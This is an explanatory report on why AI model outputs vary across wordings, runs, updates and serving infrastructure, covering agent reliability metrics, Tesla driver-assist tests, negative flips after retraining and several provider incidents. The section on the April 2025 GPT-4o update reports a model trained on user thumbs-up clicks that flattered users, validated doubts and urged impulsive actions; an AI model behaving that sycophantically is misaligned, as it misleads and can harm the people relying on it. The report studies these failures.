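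Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when the researchers took its most common result across all wordings. Yet the original wording gave a different result from the most common one for 13.9% of the questions, with gains and losses almost exactly cancelling out. For 29.7%, at least two wordings produced different results. The possible results were correct, incorrect and not attempted, so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. For other models and question sets, the share of questions where the original wording's result differed from the most common one reached 23%.

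Some of the changes might have happened without any rewording, because greedy decoding does not fully prevent other causes of variation, as the Feynman experiment shows. The models are also old now. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones, and so were models that reasoned before answering. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's result differed from its most common one for only 3.1% of questions.

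In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid grading. Under a mechanical grading method, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates. When a second language model graded the answers by meaning, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. This is a strong case against the most extreme sensitivity figures. But when people graded a sample of answers, the choice of template still changed whether the answer was right for 27% of the questions, and for nearly half of the hardest science questions.

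The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Hua and colleagues are mostly right about averages, and a company choosing between two models can usually trust a comparison made with one wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that rewording largely preserved the ranking of models, though it lowered their scores. But averages can hide differences between individual answers, which matter to a person who needs one answer to one question.

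Work from autumn 2026 shows the same difference. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of their answers. The paper argues that this much instability is disqualifying in a clinic. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts and found no statistically reliable shift in how often four models made a particular kind of choice. This is reassuring about the overall rate, but changes on individual prompts could still have cancelled each other out.

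Rewording instructions also affects models that grade other models. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), verdicts and rankings changed when the researchers rephrased the judge's instructions, even though human readers considered the wordings largely equivalent. A provider that uses such a judge to compare an old and a new version of a model should therefore give the judge the same instructions for both, and preferably repeat the comparison with several wordings.

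The accounts office can avoid most of this problem by sending every invoice with the same standard request. Its 300 clean checks then apply to the request it uses. If each clerk writes their own request, the checks are weaker evidence about any wording that few of them included.

### Agents and the difference between average and repeatable success

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company database. Its behaviour can vary more than that of a chatbot answering one question, because the result of each step affects the next. If an agent opens a different web page at the second step than it did last time, all its later steps may differ too.

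Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

- consistency, meaning that repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money;
- robustness, meaning that the agent still succeeds when someone rewords the task, a tool fails or data arrive in another format;
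- predictability, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds and separates its successes from its failures;
- safety, meaning that the agent rarely breaks rules and does little harm when it does.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings and made tools fail at random.

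Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in different orders. Most models coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse after a superficial rewording of the task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this may be because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Calibration improved noticeably, and the latest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

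The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the trend may not hold for the newest models. It also covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. Some of the variability may come from websites changing between runs rather than from the model. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so random sampling also contributes to those models' results.

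The formula for the consistency of outcomes shows what an average success rate leaves out. Suppose an agent attempts each of *N* tasks several times, and succeeds on task *t* in a fraction *p*ₜ of its attempts. Its outcome consistency is

*C* = (1/*N*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A task on which the agent always succeeds contributes 1, and so does a task on which it always fails. A task that it solves half the time contributes 0. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². (An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this metric, which readers spotted.)

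Two agents can both succeed on 90% of attempts in different ways. Agent A always succeeds on the same nine of ten tasks and always fails on the other one. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task, independent of its other attempts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that all eight of eight runs succeed on a randomly chosen task | 90% | 43% |
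| Chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

For agent B, 43% is 0.9⁸ and 0.64 is (2 × 0.9 − 1)². The two agents have the same ordinary accuracy score, but users would experience them very differently. If agent A has handled a task once, it will handle it again, and users can learn which tasks not to give it. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing a task today even if it succeeded at the same task last week. Trying again never helps when agent A fails, but it usually works with agent B, provided someone notices the failure and the first attempt did no damage.

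The consistency score means little without the success rate, because an agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. Using few runs per task also inflates an inconsistent agent's score. With only five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.71 on average rather than 0.64, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 rather than 0. An agent with a very high success rate cannot score badly. At 99% accuracy, the lowest possible consistency is about 0.96. Better models could well make consistency a minor concern for easy tasks, but they did not do so for the harder tasks in the study.

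Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but would be unacceptable if it worked alone.

### Driver assistance: three cars and four tests

Engineers had found similar problems in cars several years earlier. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) rented three 2018 Tesla Model 3s and ran four tests on them in March 2020. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to stay alert and take over when necessary. The tests examined how the cars responded to an inattentive driver.

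On the highway, the driver let go of the wheel and touched it only when the car alerted them to do so. On a closed track, the cars then approached a simulated construction site, where a painted line led them out of a lane blocked by traffic cones. In the lane departure test, the driver turned Autopilot off and nudged the car towards the edge of the road to see whether it would sound a warning or steer back. In the last test, Autopilot drove into two sharp curves with no lane markings while the driver ignored every warning.

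| Test and outcome | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: hands-free cycles that ended in unsafe driving | 0 of 62 | 7 of 23 | 0 of 64 |
| Highway: cycles in which Autopilot switched itself off | 1 of 62 | 1 of 23 | 3 of 64 |
| Construction site: runs in which the car failed to avoid the cones | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Construction site: runs with a warning | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
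| Lane departure: runs with neither a warning nor steering | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Curves: runs that ended in a safe stop | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The cars behaved strikingly differently, but it is hard to know why. Tesla sends software to its cars over the air, and the three cars did not all run the same version. According to the main text of the report, Car 1 used version 2020.4.1 on the track and 2020.8.1 on the highway, Car 2 used 2020.12 throughout, and Car 3 used 2020.4.1 throughout. An appendix lists the versions differently. Car 2 also had all-wheel drive and a newer computer chip.

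Either the latest update, which Car 2 received the evening before testing, or recent charging could have caused its failures. Its owner had noticed similar trouble with earlier versions, usually in the first hour or two after fast charging, and the researchers had charged the car shortly before the tests. With one car for each combination of software and hardware, no analysis can separate these explanations. Ten failures out of ten at the construction site are good evidence that this car would fail there again under the same conditions, but weak evidence about other cars with the same software.

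Differences between runs of a single car are more informative, because its hardware stayed the same, as did its software on a given day. In the lane departure test, every car sometimes reacted and sometimes did nothing. In the curves, Car 2 started from the same place at the same speed each time, but gave its first warning within about 170 feet in five runs and only after about 1,240 feet in the other five. The light may have differed, and there was weak statistical evidence that brightness affected the early warnings. If so, Car 2 was reacting to a change in its input that a driver would hardly notice, much as a language model can react to a change of wording. The rest of the sequence was very regular, with the second warning coming 10 seconds after the first, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a second.

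Testing more cars over several updates makes it easier to distinguish the effects of software from differences between cars. Harrington and Nagarajan (2025), in *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates*, report 148 tests of five Model 3s from the 2018 to 2020 model years over four calendar years. The cars approached stationary targets at 35 to 80 miles per hour, by day and by night. In 2022, during the testing period, Tesla switched from a system that combined cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors to one that relied on cameras alone.

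Forward collision warnings were consistent and repeatable across all the tests and software versions. When automatic emergency braking engaged, the cars braked hard, at more than 1 *g*, but that figure doesn't measure how often it engaged. These results do not contradict the 2020 study, which tested lane keeping and driver monitoring. They show that a function can work as before even after a major update. Drivers still can't assume this will be true of the next update, and it is for regulators to decide whether manufacturers should have to demonstrate it.

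### Repeatable mistakes and useful variety

At the construction site, Car 2 steered towards the cones in all ten runs, so it would do well on a test of consistency. A deterministic language model can also be consistently wrong. Qin and colleagues state that a serving program can satisfy their definition of determinism while producing output that differs from what the model should compute. Even if the program computes everything correctly, the model may give the top score to the wrong total. Greedy decoding would then print the wrong total every time, whereas random sampling would sometimes print the right one.

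Determinism is valuable mainly because it makes errors easier to investigate. When a customer complains about an answer, an engineer can reproduce it without recreating the server traffic at the time. A developer who edits a prompt can tell that a new answer comes from the edit. If a provider guaranteed identical output for a fixed configuration, users could tell from a single changed answer that the configuration had changed. Without such a guarantee, they have to compare many answers statistically to detect a change.

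For some tasks, such as suggesting ten names for a new café, people want the answers to differ. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to invent creatures that live on other planets and scores them for novelty, collects ten responses to each wording of the prompt because one creature would reveal little about a model's range. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving similarity of steps out of the consistency score for open-ended creative work. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes much further, calling variability the "heartbeat" of artificial cognition in its subtitle. This claim is overstated for tasks like deciding refunds or making diagnoses, where two customers or patients with the same facts should get the same result.

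Variety can also help with tasks that have one right answer, because disagreement between runs is a warning. If agent B attempts a task three times and the user takes the majority result, its success rate rises from 90% to 97%. The gain depends on the errors being independent, so agent A, which makes the same mistake three times, gains nothing. Rewording can expose some errors that repetition would miss. Faghih and colleagues had models write several versions of a factual question before answering it. This increased the share of correct answers for six of the seven models, but for some it increased the share of wrong answers far more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12% while its wrong ones rose from 40% to 68%, because it left far fewer questions unanswered.

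The accounts office could have the model read each invoice twice, with two different requests, and send the invoice to a clerk whenever the totals differ. That would catch many of the random errors at twice the price. It would miss any invoice that the model misreads the same way both times, so the clerk should still check a sample of the invoices with matching totals.

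## Model updates: why retraining changes behaviour nobody meant to change

Training a model for one purpose often changes how it does other things, and the tests a provider runs before release can easily miss these changes. Suppose the accounts office's provider trains a new version of its model to write better marketing copy. The office never asks for marketing copy, but the new version may also read its invoices differently.

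### Why training for one goal moves other behaviour

A language model's tasks share parameters, so retraining it to write better marketing copy also shifts the scores of tokens in unrelated answers, such as those about invoices. If two tokens had nearly equal scores, this shift can change which one the model outputs. Unless the provider includes invoices in the new training, nothing in that training restores the original invoice answers.

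Retraining changes which mistakes a model makes, even when no change is intended. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training images but started from different random parameters. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. Replacing one classifier with the other would leave accuracy unchanged, but about 5% of the images would be newly misclassified and another 5% newly classified correctly. In a further test, both versions started from the same pretrained parameters, and 7.8% of the images were still newly misclassified.

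For chatbots, the training goal is another source of unintended change. Providers shape a chatbot's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The provider wants answers that are correct, helpful and safe, but it can train only on things it can score, such as a match with an answer key or a user's click on a thumbs-up. These are proxies for those qualities, and training favours whatever raises the score, including habits that nobody had in mind when choosing the signals.

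Before release, the provider compares the new version with the old one on a set of tests. The tests cover only part of what people use the model for, so the provider doesn't notice when performance gets worse elsewhere. It can also miss a decline on some test questions if larger gains on others raise the average score.

### Counting what an update breaks

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the office runs both versions on 1,000 invoices with known totals. The old version reads 90% correctly and the new one 93%.

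| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new version gains three points because it corrects 70 of the old version's mistakes and makes 40 new ones. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip from right to wrong, which here is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps. Here it is 860 out of 900, or 95.6%. If *A* is the old version's accuracy and *C* is the compatibility score, the negative flip rate is *A*(1 − *C*).

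Papers use different denominators for the "negative flip rate". Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of answers the old version got right, which would make the office's rate 4.4%. The gap between the definitions grows as the old version's accuracy falls.

The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 70 negative flips, since the new version makes 70 mistakes in all. If the two versions' mistakes were independent, the expected negative flip rate would be 0.90 × 0.07, or 6.3%. Yan and colleagues divide the actual rate by this figure to compare updates between models of different accuracy. The office's result is 63%, so its update caused somewhat fewer negative flips than independent mistakes would have.

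The 40 new mistakes may well do more harm than the 70 corrections do good. After months of use, the clerks know which suppliers' invoices the old version misread, and they check those. They have stopped checking the rest, which is where all 40 of the new mistakes are. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a program's predictions about elderly patients. Its developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients. (In their experiment with human users, an update of this kind made the people and the program together perform worse.)

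Retraining can make a simple prediction program fail on many cases it used to get right. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then again on 5,000, using data on re-arrest, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The retrained versions all performed better overall, but they got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old versions had got right. These figures are probably lower than usual, because few real updates replace a version trained on so little data.

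### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

The best-known measurements of an updated chatbot come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The researchers ran the same prompts, at a temperature of 0.1, on the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time.

In one task, the models had to decide whether a number is prime, reasoning step by step. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March but only 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported as a complete reversal. GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%, according to Fortune (2023).

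Every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version carried out the divisions. The March version listed the possible factors and then stated that none of them divided the number. The critique therefore distinguishes capability, which a model acquires mostly in the long first stage of training, from behaviour, which cheaper later training often changes. It argues that the update changed how GPT-4 tended to answer, and that the original study did not show that the model had lost an ability.

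Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average response shrank from 638 characters to about 4 because it had stopped showing any steps. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step had raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June.

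The critique is right that the first version of the test was misleading, and the drop from 97.6% to 2.4% should not be cited as a loss of mathematical skill. But the March version was not merely guessing on the balanced test, or it would have scored about 50%. The results probably differ because the critique excluded composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. Many of those were even or ended in 5, so the March version could rule them out in one line. Anyone who used that prompt in June got worse answers than in March, even if the model could still do better with a different prompt. The critique concedes that this distinction is "little comfort to a frustrated ChatGPT user".

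The programming results show even more clearly how an update can improve a skill and break a product that depends on it. The researchers asked GPT-4 for code only and sent its output straight to an automatic judge. The share of answers that ran and passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which help people reading in a chat window but stop the code from running. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%.

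After an update, GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The share of opinion-poll questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. On the same poll, GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion in 27% of cases after its update. Chance explains only a small part of that change, because two runs of GPT-3.5's March version, from before the update, disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the updated June version disagreed on 7.0%.

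Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time. The June version complied 0.5% of the time, because it kept capitalising the first letter. It also answered fewer sensitive questions, 5% compared with 21%, and was harder to trick into answering them. The researchers think OpenAI had probably strengthened its safety measures. They could not see how OpenAI had trained either version, and their study cannot show whether the safety work also made GPT-4 worse at following harmless instructions.

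### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

More is known about a later ChatGPT update that went wrong, because OpenAI published two accounts of it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses tended to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

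The update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer the more agreeable of two answers, so a model trained on their clicks learns to agree. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

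OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways before launching it. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model. Some worried about its changed tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no evaluation in its release process measured it. OpenAI launched the update because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable, despite the testers' unease.

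The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. It relied on users' ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use, so it favoured much the same behaviour as the new training signal did. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, it raises both the reward and the test result. A user may also enjoy being agreed with but regret the advice a month later, which a short test would miss.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it did not explain the differences in enough detail in its release notes.

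OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behavioural issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its release tests, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI wrote these accounts itself, within days, and calls its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not publish a measurement of how much more sycophantic the new version was, or report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the problem went away. The explanation is plausible and runs against the company's interest, but outsiders cannot test it.

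### Regressions in newer models

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) show in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* that newer versions of models still get some answers wrong that earlier versions got right, though how many depends heavily on the update. They had successive versions of several models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the prompts fixed and compared the grades with those of human assessors.

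With a simple prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the assessors from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. The study reports a regression rate of 28.0%, which it describes as a share of the older model's correct grades. That would be too small to explain a fall of more than 20 points, so the rate must be a share of all grades. In that case, GPT-5 Mini got roughly half of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades wrong.

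With a more elaborate prompt, which had the model rate how well each passage answered a fixed list of questions, the same update raised average agreement on both sets but changed 11.5% of the grades from right to wrong. A provider that tested only with this prompt would have counted the update as a success, while a customer using the first prompt would have considered it a serious failure.

Small updates caused far fewer regressions. Google released Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash within a few months in 2026, and the last step, from 3.7 to 3.8, had a regression rate of 2.3% with the simple prompt. Some of those regressions may be run-to-run variability. The researchers repeated the test three times and found the averages very stable, but individual grades can change even when the average doesn't.

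Returning to an older version can be worse than updating. With the simple prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of grades from right to wrong, and moving back did the same to 21.8%. A customer used to the new version who switches back to save money loses every correction the update made.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each and counted a question as changed only if the difference between versions was larger than the noise between runs. From Llama 3 to 3.1, average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, but the model became reliably worse on about 10% of the questions. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, but the model became reliably worse on about 13%. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen got worse at law.

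Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many questions would seem to get worse by chance. Llama's losses exceeded the chance level but Qwen's did not, so the 13% is weak evidence of real harm. A single comparison is also unreliable. For Llama, a quarter of the questions that flipped in one run at temperature zero had not reliably changed, and single runs missed 42% of those that had. The office's 40 negative flips would therefore probably include some invoices that both versions read correctly on most attempts.

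### Training that penalises new mistakes

Ordinary training takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a term that does. If *L* is the usual measure of error that training reduces, the new objective is

*L* + *λD*

where *D* is the same error measured only on the examples that the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much those examples count. For their simple classifiers, a moderate *λ* improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while pushing compatibility higher cost more.

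Yan and colleagues tried what amounts to the same method on image networks, where it worked badly. On one set of images it lowered the negative flip rate only from 6.44% to 5.72%, and on another it raised the rate from 7.77% to 11.07%. They had more success with focal distillation. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, including how strongly it favours each option. In the focal version, the penalty for departing from the old model's output on a training example is

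(*α* + *β* · *r*) × distance between the two outputs

where *r* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The best setting was *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, so that examples the old model got right counted six times as much as the others. Setting *α* to 0, so that the new model imitated only successes, worked much less well. Some imitation of the old model's mistakes seems to be part of the price.

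| Update | Training | Negative flip rate | New version's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | Ordinary | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| | Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| Larger network | Ordinary | 4.89% | 25.85% |
| | Focal distillation | 2.92% | 26.53% |
| Larger network and more training data | Ordinary | 3.56% | 23.81% |
| | Focal distillation | 2.44% | 27.90% |

When the two versions have the same design, focal distillation removes most of the negative flips with almost no loss of accuracy. When the new version is much better, the loss is harder to justify. In the last pair of rows, the developer would accept about four more errors per 100 images to avoid about one negative flip. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks did better than focal distillation when the design stayed the same, with a negative flip rate of 1.70% and no loss of accuracy, but it takes 16 times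 the computation, which rules it out for most large services. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports a similar trade-off when a classifier has to learn new categories, because protecting the old ones can leave the new ones poorly learned.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models with adapters, small sets of extra parameters that fit a general model to one task. For each new base model, they trained a compatibility adapter on the task's examples. Training pulled this adapter towards the new version's probabilities where it predicted the next token correctly, and towards the old version's where it did not.

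The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy on a test of everyday language understanding (72.7% and 72.9%), but about 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong. With the compatibility adapter, that share fell to 6.1% and accuracy rose to 79.5%, perhaps because the adapter combined information from the two versions. The method helped far less when the versions differed greatly. Microsoft's small model Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, and its successor, Phi 1.5, solved 30.0%. The adapter lowered Phi 1.5's score to 27.0% and prevented almost none of the changes from right to wrong, because Phi 1 gave too few correct answers for the adapter to learn much from them.

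These models are old and small, and the method needs a defined task with correct answers to train on. A general chatbot handles more tasks than its provider has examples for. Many qualities users care about, such as tone, also have no single right answer to preserve. For those qualities, *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a training objective that combines current preferences with a penalty for moving away from behaviour the developer has already validated. Such a penalty might have limited the change in GPT-4o's manner, but only if OpenAI had kept it strong enough to outweigh the new reward signal. It would also slow changes that the developer wants.

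Other methods are meant to repair a new version after training. *RAGFlip* (2026) credits Schumann and colleagues with a method that mixes the old and new models' weights, which reduces negative flips while keeping the update's gains. *Beyond Learning* (2026) proposes transplanting layers to restore a lost function without retraining. This assumes the computation for a task is concentrated in a few layers, which is hard to establish in an opaque network.

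A company with both versions could also keep the old one running and use it for the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that would identify those requests, using open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. No signal worked best on every task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text often helped on harder mathematics and programming.

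They then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In one update this caught 40% of the negative flips on school mathematics problems, but it also lost some of the new version's corrections. Of the three updates they discuss in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a set of just 164 programming problems. The method requires access to the models' internal scores, so the accounts office could not use it with most hosted models. The office would also have to pay for both versions, and the provider could still retire the old one.

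## Changes around the model: routing, prompts, settings and bugs

Even if the provider kept the old version available, the accounts office could get different answers from it next month, because the provider can change other parts of the serving stack without changing the weights. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic eventually blamed a default setting, a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and two sentences of instructions.

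### What each layer can alter

One new line in the system prompt can affect every answer, so OpenAI could use a new prompt as its first fix for GPT-4o's flattery.

Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers. More thinking usually gives better answers but longer waits. When OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose a thinking time for GPT-5, the default was "Standard", according to a copy of the release notes on Devicebase. A default can also combine an effort level with a model. In October 2026, OpenAI told some subscribers that its default presets might now show them GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

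A provider that changes how its software summarises long sessions also changes the information the model has about the job. When a session with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, nearly fills the space available for text, the software has the model summarise the conversation, clears the rest and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that accuracy fell in OpenAI's tests as the number of compactions in a session rose.

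Safety filters can block a request or hand it to another model, and they may react to text the user never typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on Fable 5 also cover files, web search results and stored memory. If a clerk uploads an invoice for laboratory toxins and asks only for the total, the invoice could in principle trigger a biology filter.

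Routing can put several models behind one name. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router chose among several models, including a fast small one and slower ones that reason at length (Fortune, 2025). The router broke for part of a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). On that account, nothing was wrong with the models themselves.

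Number precision is the number of digits the computer keeps. *Why Stochastic Rounding is Essential for Modern Generative AI* (Weinmeister, 2025) explains that the industry is moving to lower precision because memory is a bottleneck. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, illustrates the loss of accuracy with an example in decimals. A computer can multiply 9.111 by 9.222 using only the leading digits, 9.1 × 9.2, which gives 83.72. If it also adds two of the smaller products, it gets 84.02, which is correct to two decimal places. On Google's TPU chips, one setting determines how many of these products the chip adds, so changing the setting can change the result of the same multiplication. As with batch size, the difference matters to a user mainly when two tokens are nearly tied.

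At the bottom of the stack, a compiler translates the serving program into instructions for a particular chip. An error in that translation can make a correct program produce wrong results. Performance can also vary with the hardware. Tibo's team ran the same tests on each type of hardware that served Codex, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and took them out of service.

### Three overlapping bugs in August and September 2025

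Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) condenses Anthropic's account of three bugs with different causes in the summer of 2025.

The first appeared on 5 August, when the routing system began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident. The share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's cloud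 service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. One user could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. For the accounts office, this would have undermined the independence that the rule of three assumes. If three hundred clean invoices had all gone to the right servers, they would have given no evidence about how the wrong servers performed.

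The second bug began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug was the hardest to find. Before drawing a token, the serving software keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a threshold such as 99%. To find these quickly, Anthropic used an approximate search that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. But a hidden fault in the TPU compiler sometimes made the search lose the most likely token at certain batch sizes. If the correct digit of an invoice total had a probability of 98%, the software could discard it and draw from the wrong ones.

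A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault. Engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate search with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

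The misrouting lasted a month before Anthropic corrected it on 4 September, and the fix took two more weeks to reach every platform. Anthropic's tests had not detected the decline that users described. In passages that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The reports were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

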